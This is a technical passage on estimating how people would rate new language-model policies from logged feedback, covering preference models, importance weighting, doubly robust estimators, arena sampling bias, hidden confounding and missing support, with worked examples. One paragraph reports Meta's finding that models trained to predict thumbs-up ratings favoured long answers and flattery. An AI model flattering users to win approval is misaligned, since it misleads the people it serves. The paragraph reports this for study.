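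Under Bradley–Terry, odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. The model in the example beats the weak rival at odds of 4 to 1, and the strong rival beats the model at odds of 3 to 2. The strong rival should therefore beat the weak one at odds of 6 to 1, or 86% of the time, even if nobody compared them. If that prediction is right, a large enough log gives the same scores whatever the mix of opponents. If people prefer the strong rival over the weak one only 60% of the time, no three scores can match all three win rates, and the fitted scores are a compromise weighted toward the pairs the site showed most.

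The Plackett–Luce model extends this to rankings of $K$ responses. A person picks a favourite with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, then picks the next from what remains, and so on:

$$P(a_1 \succ a_2 \succ \dots \succ a_K \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r(x,a_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{r(x,a_j)}}$$

Under Plackett–Luce, if three responses have $e^r$ values of 3, 2 and 1, the person ranks them in that order with probability 3/6 × 2/3 = 1/3. With two responses, the model is the same as Bradley–Terry.

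### Weighting sets of responses

In *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024) asked whether people's rankings of one language model's responses could be used to evaluate another model. In their setting, a policy produces an ordered list of $K$ responses from $L$ possible ones, and a person reorders the list. The policy's value is the probability that its first response is also the person's favourite.

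Three of their estimators carry over directly from single ratings. The direct method fits a Plackett–Luce model to the rankings and predicts how often the target policy's first response would win. IPS weights each logged list by $\pi(A \mid x)/\pi_0(A \mid x)$, where $A$ is the whole ordered list, and the doubly robust estimator combines the two.

The trouble with IPS here is the number of possible lists. Seven responses can be put in 5,040 orders, so the probability of any one order is usually tiny and the weights vary wildly. Bhargava and colleagues noticed that the order often doesn't matter. If a person's favourite depends only on which responses they saw, a list in any order reveals which response the target policy should have put first. Their SetIPS estimator therefore weights the unordered set $S$:

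$$w(x,S) = \frac{\nu(S \mid x)}{\nu_0(S \mid x)}, \qquad \hat V_{\text{SetIPS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i, S_i)\,\pi(a^*_i \mid S_i, x_i)$$

The probabilities that the target and logging policies produce the set, in any order, are $\nu$ and $\nu_0$ respectively. The last factor is the probability that the target policy puts the person's favourite, $a^*_i$, first.

Consider an example in which every list contains the same three responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The target policy puts them first with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the logging policy with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The target policy produces the order $a, b, c$ with probability 0.6 × 0.3/0.4 = 0.45, and the logging policy with probability 0.1 × 0.3/0.9, or about 0.033. If a person sees $a, b, c$ and likes $a$ best, IPS counts the record as 13.5, the ratio of these two probabilities. If they see $c, b, a$ and like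 $a$ best, IPS counts the record as 0 because the first response in the logged list lost. SetIPS counts both records as 0.6, the target policy's probability of putting $a$ first, with a weight of 1 because both policies always produce the same set.

When lists contain only some of the possible responses, the weights no longer cancel, but they still vary less than weights on ordered lists. Bhargava and colleagues also make a small error in calculating the last factor. They divide the favourite's probability by the total for the set, which is exact only if the list contains every response. For lists of two from the example, the chance that $a$ comes before $b$ is 0.667 under their formula but 0.636 under their own rule for generating lists. A service can avoid this bias by calculating the factor from the list probabilities. A bigger worry is that people may favour whichever response comes first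 on the screen, which would make the order matter.

In simulations with seven possible responses, a doubly robust version of SetIPS had the smallest error when the outcome model was correct. Plain IPS did worst when lists contained all seven. Adding noise to the outcome model's inputs made the direct method worse than the IPS methods but affected the doubly robust methods less. A second test used 500 prompts from Nectar, a public dataset with seven responses to each prompt. The small model Phi3 was the logging policy, and the target policy moved gradually toward Llama3. SetIPS did best for lists of more than two responses. The direct method did well for pairs because most comparisons were close to even, so a constant guess of 0.5 was nearly right. These tests favor weighting because they allow only seven responses to a prompt, while a deployed model can write far more.

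This definition of value compares a policy's first response with the same policy's other responses, so a policy that lists two poor answers in the right order can score as well as one that does the same with two excellent answers. A test of whether people would prefer a new policy to the current one has to compare the new policy's responses with responses from outside that policy.

### Total preference and its reference

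The total preference of a policy $\pi$ over a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that a person prefers a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$p(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[g(x, y, y')\big]$$

The function $g(x,y,y')$ is the probability that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$ for request $x$. A policy's total preference over itself is 1/2. The definition does not require a Bradley–Terry model or any other way of scoring responses.

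But the policy with the highest total preference can depend on the reference. Suppose a service has three profiles and three equally large groups of users, whom it cannot tell apart:

| Group | Favourite | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | candid | deferential | brief |
| 2 | deferential | brief | candid |
| 3 | brief | candid | deferential |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer candid answers to deferential ones, so candid beats deferential two-thirds of the time. Groups 1 and 2 prefer deferential to brief, and groups 2 and 3 prefer brief to candid, so those comparisons have the same margin. Each person has a consistent ranking, but the population's preferences form a cycle. The best policy therefore depends on the reference, and is always candid if the reference is always deferential, but always brief if the reference is always candid.

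A service that made each winner its new reference would cycle through the same profiles forever, and each change would look like an improvement because two-thirds of users would prefer it. If the service recorded each user's group, it could end the cycle by serving each group its favourite. That policy has a total preference of 5/6 over any single profile, counting a tie as half a win.

### The doubly robust version

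Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, estimate total preference from pairs in which both responses came from the reference policy, which is therefore also the logging policy. The direct method fits a preference model $\hat g$ and compares new responses from $\pi$ with the logged ones. The importance-sampling estimator uses the weight $w(y,x) = \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$:

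$$\hat p_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[w(y_i^{(1)}, x_i)\,z_i + w(y_i^{(2)}, x_i)\,(1 - z_i)\Big]$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if the person preferred the first response and 0 otherwise. Only one response in each term needs a weight, because the other already comes from the reference policy. Every pair counts twice, once with each response as the opponent, which reduces the variance.

The doubly robust estimator adds a weighted correction to the direct method:

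$$\hat p_{\text{DR}} = \hat p_{\text{DM}} + \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[w(y_i^{(1)}, x_i) - w(y_i^{(2)}, x_i)\Big]\Big[z_i - \hat g(x_i, y_i^{(1)}, y_i^{(2)})\Big]$$

As with single ratings, the doubly robust estimator is consistent if either the preference model or the reference policy's probabilities are correct, and its bias depends on the product of the two errors.

The circular preferences above show how the correction helps when Bradley–Terry is wrong. Suppose the reference policy is deferential 80% of the time and brief or candid 10% of the time each. The total preference for always answering candidly is 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.617. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of all three comparisons gives every profile the same score, so the direct method predicts 0.5. With the correct propensities, candid responses have a weight of 10 and the others 0. The correction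 adds 0.133 from comparisons with deferential answers and subtracts 0.017 from comparisons with brief ones, which brings the estimate to 0.617. This estimate is correct for this reference policy, but a different reference policy could give a different value.

Xu and colleagues tested the estimator on computer-written film reviews. They fine-tuned a language model on IMDb reviews to serve as the reference policy, used a sentiment classifier to choose the more positive review in each pair, and trained a second policy on those choices. The true total preference for the second policy was 0.681. They ran 500 simulations in which the preference model and the reference policy were each either right or wrong. The wrong preference model gave random numbers between 0 and 1, and the wrong reference policy was the language model before fine-tuning. With both wrong, the error was much larger than in the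 other cases and barely improved beyond 800 pairs. With either one right, it fell substantially with more data, and with both right it was close to zero at 1,500 pairs. The simulations did not cover the case in which both are slightly wrong.

They also trained language models to maximise the estimate, with a penalty for moving too far from the reference policy, and compared them with models trained by standard methods, including PPO and DPO. PPO trains a model to score well on a fitted reward model. DPO learns directly from the comparisons without a reward model, but it depends on Bradley–Terry and on having the right reference policy.

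On summaries of Reddit posts, where the assumed reference policy was wrong, the doubly robust method won between 57.5% and 98.5% of comparisons against seven variants of DPO. On a dataset of conversations whose preferences probably do not fit the Bradley–Terry model, it won 57% of comparisons against PPO, although both methods used the same Bradley–Terry reward model. A GPT-4o-based judge decided these comparisons, so they are weaker evidence of what people would prefer than human judgments would be.

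### RouteLLM

RouteLLM (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) was the best-known early router to learn from comparisons. It was trained on 80,000 votes from Chatbot Arena to choose between an expensive strong model and a cheap weak one. The router predicts the probability that the strong model's answer would win and sends the query to the weak model if that probability falls below a threshold, so raising the threshold saves money.

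The votes covered 64 models, and any given pair accounted for less than 0.1% of them on average. Ong and colleagues therefore sorted the models into ten tiers by leaderboard score, treating the top two tiers as strong and the third as weak. They discarded the responses and kept only the query and the winner. Grouping the models gives the router more votes to learn from, but the rate at which strong models beat weak ones becomes an average over many pairs, weighted by how often the site showed each pair. None of their four prediction methods weights a vote by its pair's propensity.

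The test measured what share of queries each router had to send to GPT-4 to close half the quality gap between GPT-4 and the weaker model, Mixtral 8x7B. On MT Bench, a set of open-ended questions, the best router trained on arena votes alone needed 25%, while random routing needed 49%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the four routers needed between 45% and 56%, which is close to random. On school mathematics problems, all four did slightly worse than random.

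Adding about 1,500 MMLU questions with known answers lowered the MMLU figures to 35–41%. For the mathematics problems, the researchers added about 120,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4, which cost about $700, and the figures fell to 34–45%. They attribute the poor early results mainly to the difference between arena prompts and test questions. That explanation fits, and reweighting the pairs would not have fixed that difference. The extra data also compared answers from both kinds of model to the same question, so the training signal no longer depended only on which pairs the arena had shown.

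### Unequal sampling in public arenas

Arena deliberately sampled model pairs unevenly from early on. Chiang and colleagues concentrated votes on pairs of models with similar performance, which take more votes to tell apart. When fitting Bradley–Terry scores, they weighted each vote by the inverse of its pair's propensity so that the scores would represent an even mix of pairs.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found much larger differences in how often the site showed each company's models. Most of these researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. Between January and March 2025, the most-shown models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons. The highest daily shares for other companies were 22% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for the start-up Reka. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*,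 the site's operator, LMArena, disputed several other claims in the paper but confirmed that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to improve the experience for users.

If Bradley–Terry holds, unequal sampling only makes some scores less precise. But if it doesn't hold, the ranking can depend on how often each pair is sampled, even with unlimited votes, as Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*. The three profiles with circular preferences are an extreme case. If eight in ten comparisons are between candid and deferential answers, and the other two pairs get one in ten each, an unweighted Bradley–Terry fit ranks candid first. If eight in ten are instead between deferential and brief answers, it ranks deferential first. Weighting the comparisons by inverse propensity gives a three-way tie in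 both cases.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy page updated in April 2026, describes the same remedy. The site typically gives public models equal chances of appearing, but raises the chances for new and leading ones. It then reweights votes so that scores "remain unbiased" whatever the sampling probabilities. Reweighting is a reasonable answer to the 34% figure, provided the recorded probabilities are right and every pair still has some chance of appearing.

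Reweighting cannot replace comparisons that never happen, however. Singh and colleagues found that the site had almost entirely stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. The mix of prompts also changed, with the non-English share rising from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. They simulated the combined effect with four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% on the second. When the mix shifted toward the second task and D stayed in the competition, the final ranking reflected both tasks. When D was removed halfway through, its old losses still counted but it had no chance to win on the second task, and the ranking changed completely, with B and C too high and A and D too low.

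Sargent and colleagues show that estimates suffer even before a pair disappears from the logs. If the probability of showing a pair shrinks toward zero, no well-behaved estimator of its win rate can keep reducing its error at the usual rate of one over the square root of the total number of votes. Their method lets a site show some pairs less often by adding a language-model judge's predictions and correcting them with weighted human votes, much as a doubly robust estimator corrects its outcome model. In synthetic tests, this cut evaluation costs by up to 53% without losing precision. Each pair still needs a minimum share of human comparisons unless the judge reproduces every human vote. Votes are already scarce. On Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026, the data were consistent with the top model's true rank being anywhere from 1 to 29.

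## Hidden confounding: when the user's unrecorded traits drive both choice and rating

Arena chooses which two models a visitor compares, so the visitor's tastes cannot affect the pairing. Many services let users make that choice. People who pick a candid profile from a menu probably differ from people who pick a deferential one, and that difference may also affect how they rate the answers. If the log doesn't record the difference, it is a hidden confounder.

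*The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) gives two examples. A reader who likes concise prose may choose a model known for it, then rate its summaries highly. In programming, the difficulty of a codebase may affect both which assistant a developer uses and whether the patch works, so the hidden factor need not be a matter of taste. Comparison data can be confounded in the same way. *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues) shows that models trained with DPO inherit bias from confounders such as topic, style and the user's objectives.

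### A log that reverses the true order

Suppose a service lets users choose between a deferential and a candid profile when they ask for comments on their work. Half the users want reassurance and half want criticism, but the log doesn't record which each user wants.

| Users | Choose deferential | Would approve of deferential | Would approve of candid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want reassurance | 80% | 90% | 50% |
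| Want criticism | 20% | 30% | 80% |

Out of 1,000 requests, 500 get a deferential answer. Of these, 400 come from people who want reassurance, and 360 of them approve. The other 100 come from people who want criticism, and 30 of them approve. Logged approval for deferential answers is 390/500 = 0.78. The remaining 500 requests get a candid answer, which 50 of 100 people who want reassurance and 320 of 400 who want criticism approve, so logged approval is 370/500 = 0.74. But if everyone got deferential answers, approval would be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60, and if everyone got candid answers, it would be 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65. Both kinds of answer have higher approval in the log than they would if everyone got them, because most of their ratings come from people they suit. This effect is larger for deferential answers, so they rank above candid ones in the log.

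Inverse propensity scoring does not correct the mistake. Half of all users chose each profile, so the analyst uses a propensity of 0.5 and gives each deferential record a weight of 2. The estimate is 2 × 390/1,000 = 0.78 for always answering deferentially and 0.74 for always answering candidly.

The doubly robust estimator gives the same figures. An outcome model fitted to the log predicts 0.78 for deferential answers, and its errors average zero, so the correction is zero. An analyst who starts instead from the true value, 0.60, ends up with the same wrong estimate. The log contains 390 approvals where this model predicts 300, so the correction is 2 × 90/1,000 = 0.18, which raises the estimate to 0.78.

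Double robustness protects against a poor description of the log, but here both components match the log exactly, since half the users chose deferential answers and 78% of those users approved. The estimate is wrong because it treats the people who chose a profile as typical of everyone. The average weight is exactly 1, so that check doesn't reveal the problem. With a million requests, the 95% confidence interval for the deferential profile would run from about 0.779 to 0.781, while the true value is 0.60.

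If the log recorded what each user wanted, the analyst could use the true propensities of 0.8 and 0.2. The estimates would then be (360/0.8 + 30/0.2)/1,000 = 0.60 and (50/0.2 + 320/0.8)/1,000 = 0.65, both of which are correct.

We can calculate the bias in general. For requests with the same recorded context, let $e(a,U)$ be the probability that a user with hidden trait $U$ gets option $a$, let $q(a,U)$ be that user's average rating of it, and let $e(a)$ be the overall propensity. Then

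$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid A=a] - \mathbb{E}[Y(a)] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}\big(e(a,U),\,q(a,U)\big)}{e(a)}$$

For the deferential profile, the covariance is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the bias is 0.09/0.5 = 0.18. Approval of the candid profile differs half as much between the two groups, so the bias for that profile is 0.09. A trait that affects only the choice or only the rating has a covariance of zero, so it causes no bias.

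The example also shows a risk in replacing a menu with a router. Approval over the whole log is 0.76, higher than either profile would get if it were served to everyone, because most users picked what suited them. A router that assigned profiles by a fair coin toss would match the recorded propensities, so every importance weight would be 1. Its estimated value would therefore also be 0.76, but its true value would be only 0.625.

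### When the recorded context is enough

A router that reads only what the log also records is safe from this problem. Suppose it chooses a profile from the text of the request and a random draw. Two users who type the same request then have the same chance of a candid answer, whatever they privately want. Their wishes still affect their ratings, but they cannot affect the choice, so the covariance is zero for each request. (A router with no random draw is also free of hidden confounding, but its log lacks support for the options it never chose.)

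This protection can fail if the router uses something the log leaves out, such as a memory of earlier conversations or how close the user is to a usage limit. It can also fail if the analyst simplifies the context. If the router responds to the tone of a conversation but the analyst adjusts only for its topic, tone becomes a hidden confounder even though the service has the transcript. A service that records the actual probability of each choice avoids this second problem, because inverse propensity scoring needs only that probability.

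When users override the router, their own preferences again affect which answer they get. If people who dislike a deferential answer switch to the candid profile, the profile behind the final answer in the log depends partly on what they wanted. One remedy is to define the option as whatever the router served first and count later switches as part of the outcome. This estimates the effect of the router's first choice, including how users respond to it.

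When users choose for themselves, the recorded context is enough only if it captures every reason for their choice that also affects their rating. A prompt may reveal some of those reasons, as when someone writes "please be gentle", and earlier conversations may reveal more. Suppose the history in the example identifies a user's group correctly 80% of the time for both groups. Adjusting for it gives 0.73 for deferential and 0.72 for candid, which is still the wrong order. At 90% accuracy, the estimates are 0.684 and 0.692. The order is now correct, but both estimates are still too high, and the gap is less than one percentage point instead of five.

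Recording the full text of the answer doesn't remove the bias either. Jin and Syrgkanis show that confounding remains even among users who made the same request and received the same output, if a hidden trait influenced their choice of model. For example, if two people read the same candid comments, the one who chose a model for its candour is more likely to approve of them. Their solution combines a small randomised experiment with regenerated outputs.

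Frauen and colleagues leave open whether the logged context is enough for routing. As an alternative, they suggest partial identification, which means estimating a range of possible values instead of a single one. For automatic routers, engineers can settle the question by checking which inputs the router uses and recording them. When users choose from a menu, logging cannot establish that every relevant motive has been captured, so it is more honest to report a range.

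### Bounding the effect of a hidden trait

Sensitivity analysis asks how much a hidden confounder could change an estimate. A common version is the marginal sensitivity model, which Tan introduced in 2006. It uses a number $\Gamma$, at least 1, to limit how far a user's true odds of getting an option can depart from the recorded odds. Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, write the limit as

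$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \;\le\; \frac{e(a,x)}{1-e(a,x)} \cdot \frac{1-e(a,x,u)}{e(a,x,u)} \;\le\; \Gamma$$

Here $e(a,x)$ is the recorded propensity, and $e(a,x,u)$ is the true propensity for users with hidden trait $u$. If $\Gamma = 1$, the two are equal and there is no hidden confounding. In the example, the recorded odds of choosing the deferential option are 1 to 1, but the true odds are 4 to 1 for people who want reassurance and 1 to 4 for people who want criticism, so $\Gamma = 4$.

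Suppose an analyst knows that $\Gamma = 4$ but nothing else about the hidden trait. The true propensities then lie between 0.2 and 0.8, so each record's correct weight is between 1/0.8 = 1.25 and 1/0.2 = 5, not necessarily 2. The weights of the 500 deferential records must still sum to 1,000, because those records represent all 1,000 requests. The most extreme way to meet both conditions is to give 100 records a weight of 5 and the other 400 a weight of 1.25.

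The analyst gets the lowest estimate by giving the 100 large weights to users who disapproved, which yields (390 × 1.25)/1,000 = 0.4875. Giving them to users who approved yields the highest, (100 × 5 + 290 × 1.25)/1,000 = 0.8625. The same calculation for the candid profile gives a range of 0.4625 to 0.8375. Both ranges contain the true values of 0.60 and 0.65, but they overlap so much that the analyst can't tell which profile is better.

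These bounds are sharp, meaning that no narrower range follows from the log and the assumed $\Gamma$. The general formula, which Hess and colleagues take from earlier work, also splits the ratings of an option into two groups. For the upper bound, the highest-rated fraction $1/(1+\Gamma)$ gets the larger of two weights and the rest get the smaller:

$$c^+ = \Gamma + (1-\Gamma)\,e(a,x), \qquad c^- = \frac{1}{\Gamma} + \Big(1-\frac{1}{\Gamma}\Big)e(a,x)$$

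For the lower bound, the lowest-rated fraction $1/(1+\Gamma)$ of the option's records gets the larger weight. The weights average 1 over all the option's records. In the example they are 2.5 and 0.625, the earlier weights of 5 and 1.25 divided by 2. To bound a policy's value, the analyst averages the bounds for its options, weighted by how often the policy would serve each one.

Much weaker confounding could cast doubt on the ranking of the two profiles. For small $\Gamma$, the lower bound for the deferential profile is $1 - 0.11(1+\Gamma)$, and the upper bound for the candid profile is $1 - 0.13(1+1/\Gamma)$. These bounds meet at 0.76 when $\Gamma = 13/11$, or about 1.18, which corresponds to true propensities between 0.46 and 0.54. A trait that changed users' chance of choosing deferential answers by about four percentage points could therefore cancel the deferential profile's apparent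 lead.

At the other extreme, setting no limit on $\Gamma$ gives ranges of 0.39 to 0.89 for deferential and 0.37 to 0.87 for candid. These ranges are 0.5 wide because each profile has ratings from only half the users. Limiting $\Gamma$ to 4 narrows them to 0.375, so that assumption rules out fairly little.

The right $\Gamma$ can't be determined from the log. Hess and colleagues suggest choosing it from knowledge of the field or with heuristics based on the data. For example, a service could check how much the odds of choosing a profile vary with a trait it records, such as subscription type, and ask whether a hidden trait might matter more. Wanting reassurance probably would, since it is an obvious reason to choose a deferential profile. A limit as low as 1.18 would therefore be hard to defend.

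### Choosing by the worst case

A service can also use the bounds to choose the policy that does best under the most damaging confounding that $\Gamma$ allows. A method that Kallus and Zhou proposed in 2018 searches numerically for this worst case using inverse-propensity-weighted outcomes, an approach that Hess and colleagues call unstable. Its bounds are also not sharp, so it can be too cautious. Hess and colleagues instead calculate the worst case directly from the formula above. They correct for errors in the estimated propensities and outcome distributions, and prove that their estimator of the bound has the lowest possible variance among unbiased ones.

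The comparison used simulated data with two treatments, one recorded trait and one hidden trait. The table shows how much each learned policy improved on random assignment, averaged over ten runs. The two methods that account for confounding were given the correct $\Gamma$.

| True $\Gamma$ | Standard IPS | Standard DR | Kallus and Zhou | Hess and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.30 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
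| 4 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

With weak confounding, the standard methods did best and the new one did worst because of its caution. From $\Gamma = 4$ upward the new method led, and at $\Gamma = 10$ its improvement was four times Kallus and Zhou's. When the true $\Gamma$ was 7, the new method still beat the standard doubly robust estimator with an assumed value of 100. Kallus and Zhou's method got worse when the assumed value was too high, because it fell back on the baseline policy.

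A second test used the International Stroke Trial, which randomly assigned patients to aspirin, heparin, both or neither. Hess and colleagues created hidden confounding by removing 60% of the untreated patients with above-average diastolic blood pressure and 60% of the aspirin patients with below-average pressure from the training data, then deleting the blood-pressure column. Their method found the best treatment policy overall and performed best at $\Gamma = 24$, though it did poorly at very small values of $\Gamma$. They could tell which value worked best because the trial was randomised. A service with only a confounded log would have to choose $\Gamma$ without that feedback.

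A service that chooses the policy with the highest lower bound can still choose the wrong one. In the reassurance example, the lower bound at $\Gamma = 4$ is higher for deferential (0.4875) than for candid (0.4625), so a service that had to serve one profile to everyone would choose the worse one. A service that switched only for a guaranteed improvement would make the better decision to keep its existing menu, whose approval rate of 0.76 is well above both lower bounds. Falling back on the baseline limited Kallus and Zhou's method when the baseline was random assignment, but it is sensible when the baseline already works well.

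The theorem behind the new estimator assumes that outcomes vary continuously around the point where the formula splits them, as survival times roughly do. It does not cover a chat service's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because they take only two values. An analyst can still calculate the bounds for these ratings by hand, as above.

### Instrumental variables

An instrumental variable lets us estimate an effect despite hidden confounding. It changes which option people get but has no other connection with how they rate it. Suppose the service in the example tosses a coin to decide which profile is preselected in the menu, and users can still change it.

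| Preselected profile | Want reassurance: choose deferential | Want criticism: choose deferential | All users: choose deferential | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferential | 90% | 30% | 60% | 0.755 |
| Candid | 70% | 10% | 40% | 0.765 |

On average the two groups still choose the deferential answer 80% and 20% of the time, so the combined log looks the same as before. But preselecting the deferential answer lowers approval by 0.01 and raises the share of deferential answers by 0.20. Without knowing what any user wanted, the analyst can divide the first change by the second to get −0.05, which is the true difference in approval between serving everyone deferential answers (0.60) and serving everyone candid ones (0.65).

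The method requires preselection to change what people choose, and the smaller the change, the less precise the estimate. In the example, the service would need about 180,000 requests to estimate the difference with a standard error of one percentage point, but only about 9,400 if it assigned the profiles themselves at random. Preselection must also be unrelated to users' traits. A coin toss ensures this, but preselecting whatever a user chose last time would not.

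Preselection must affect ratings only through the profile that people end up with. This assumption fails if users rate a profile higher because it is labelled "recommended", or lower because having to change the setting irritated them. The service fully controls the coin toss, but it can't fully control whether this assumption holds, even when it designs the menu.

Even when these premises hold, the result applies only to people whose choice the preselection changes. It matches the effect on everyone here because preselection shifts both groups by 20 percentage points. Suppose instead that it shifts people who want reassurance from 70% to 90% and leaves the others at 20%. Approval is then 0.78 with deferential preselected and 0.74 with candid preselected, while the shares choosing deferential are 55% and 45%. The ratio is +0.40. That is the correct effect for people who want reassurance,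 but it would badly mislead a service that planned to give everyone the same profile. (If preselection also pushed some people toward the opposite profile, the ratio might not describe any group of users.)

Events that happen to change which model a user gets, such as outages and usage limits, often violate the assumptions an instrument requires. An outage that sends traffic to a backup model may also slow the answers, which affects ratings directly. Usage limits move heavy users to a smaller model, and heavy users probably differ from others in what they like. Randomised tests provide better instruments. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on Meta's social chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, describes randomly assigning eligible users to an updated or a current model, typically with 10% of traffic in each group. If users in such a test could switch models, their original assignment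 could serve as an instrument for the model they used.

Work on instruments for language models is at an early stage. The survey *Causality for Large Language Models* (2024) lists their use in training from human feedback as a future direction. Frauen and colleagues cite a framework by Xia and colleagues, *Aligning as Debiasing* (2024), that uses instrumental variables to remove confounding biases while aligning a model. That framework is for training a model, so a service that wants to compare profiles from its logs still has to find an instrument for its own users' choices and defend each premise.

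### Selective rating

Randomising which users get each option prevents hidden confounding, but it does not solve the separate problem of which users choose to rate the option they get.

Suppose a service assigns 1,000 users at random to each of two policies, and each policy satisfies 70% of its users. Under policy A, 10% of satisfied users and 10% of unsatisfied users leave a rating, which produces 70 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down, or 70% approval. Under policy B, 10% of satisfied users leave a rating, but 20% of unsatisfied users do, which produces 70 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down, or 54% approval. The policies are equally good, but B's logged approval is 16 percentage points lower, even though users were assigned at random.

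Counting thumbs-up per answer instead of per rating would give 7% for both policies. That works here only because satisfied users rate equally often under A and B. If satisfied users of B rated half as often as those of A, A would score higher on this measure too.

*CharacterFlywheel* describes similar patterns in real use. In a small study, Meta's engineers found that users often gave a thumbs-up to the final, concrete answer but not to earlier clarifying questions. Models trained to predict thumbs-up therefore favoured long answers over clarifying questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where phrases such as "thank you" are common, and this encouraged flattery. The ratio of positive to negative ratings differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict ratings partly by recognising the task. The engineers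 did not train chatbots directly on these predictions and used them only as an additional score when ranking candidate responses.

If the chance of rating depends only on the recorded context, an analyst can correct for missing ratings by weighting the ones that exist. When people rate one in ten comments on business plans but only one in fifty recipes, each recipe rating counts five times as much. This fails when the chance of rating depends on satisfaction, because the analyst would need to know how satisfied the users who left no rating were. In the example, 870 users of policy B left no rating, so without further assumptions the share of satisfied users could be anywhere from 7% to 94%. For policy A, the range is 7% to 97%.

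Passive signals have an even larger gap. A user who copies an answer probably liked it, but one who doesn't copy it may have liked it too. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, give the example that people often copy satisfactory answers to factual questions but rarely copy anything from open-ended conversation. Their method estimates the probability $p$ that a user is satisfied and the probability $t$ that a user acts on an answer. The probability that someone who did not copy the answer was nevertheless satisfied is then

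$$\frac{p\,(1-t)}{1-pt}$$

If $p$ is 0.7 and $t$ is 0.4, this is 0.58. If $t$ is only 0.05, it rises to 0.69, so the missing copy is very weak evidence of dissatisfaction. Wang and colleagues train a model of user preferences with these probabilities and prove that the training objective is unbiased if the probabilities are correct.

That condition is hard to meet, because the log shows only how often people copy, which is the product $pt$. A copying rate of 7% could equally mean that 70% of users are satisfied and copy a tenth of the answers they like, or that 10% are satisfied and copy 70% of them. Wang and colleagues' method learned accurate preference models in tests on three public datasets, where they hid the explicit labels and simulated which users act. In a real log, separating $p$ from $t$ requires either an assumption about how each varies with the request and answer, or direct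 evidence from the silent users. A service can get that evidence by asking a random sample of users whether they were satisfied, provided nearly all of them reply.

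## When the logs do not cover the new policy

Even a log without hidden confounding may lack support, meaning that it has few or no ratings for some of what a new policy would serve. The old router may have served an option rarely or never for some kinds of request, or the option may be a new model built after the service made the log.

A deterministic router, by design, serves only one option for any given query. If it sends queries to an expensive model only when a difficulty score passes a threshold, its log contains results for that model only on hard queries and for the cheap model only on easy ones. Without further assumptions, we can use such a log to evaluate only the router that produced it, however many records it holds.

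Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, distinguish options that could never have been served from options that are merely missing from a particular sample. In the first case, the policy's value is not identified, and more data will not help. In the second, the value is identified but hard to estimate, and a larger sample may contain the option. One of their tables shows a group in which all 15 people received a treatment. The group might have been unable to go without it, or each person might have had a 1% chance of going untreated, in which case a sample of 15 would still contain no untreated people 86% of the time. Epidemiologists need background knowledge to tell which explanation is right, but engineers can usually find out by reading the router's code.

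### A gap that the estimate hides

Suppose the old router never gives candid answers to requests about personal troubles, which make up 20% of traffic. For all other requests, it chooses between candid and deferential answers with equal probability. Candid answers would get 20% approval on personal troubles and 80% elsewhere, while deferential answers get 70% everywhere. The value of always answering candidly is therefore 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, which is lower than the old router's 0.74.

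In a log of 1,000 requests, 400 received a candid answer and 320 of those users approved. Each candid record has a weight of 2, so IPS gives 640/1,000 = 0.64 and self-normalised IPS gives 640/800 = 0.80. A service that relied on the self-normalised estimate would switch to candid answers and expect approval to rise by six percentage points, but approval would fall by six.

IPS treats the missing ratings as zeros. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) prove in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* that its bias is minus the expected rating on the unsupported options. Here that is −0.2 × 0.2 = −0.04, so IPS slightly underestimates the candid policy's approval rate. If the service scores approval as 0 and disapproval as −1, IPS gives −0.16 from the same log, which corresponds to an approval rate of 0.84, a large overestimate. Self-normalised IPS gives 0.80 on either scale, because it assumes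 that candid answers would do as well on personal troubles as they do elsewhere.

This bias can mislead a service searching for the best policy, even with unlimited data. In an example from Sachdeva and colleagues, ratings run from −1 to 0. A good policy has a value of −0.1 and a bad one has a value of −0.7. If 60% of the bad policy's choices are unsupported and would all get −1, IPS leaves out −0.6 and estimates the bad policy's value as −0.1, the same as the good policy's.

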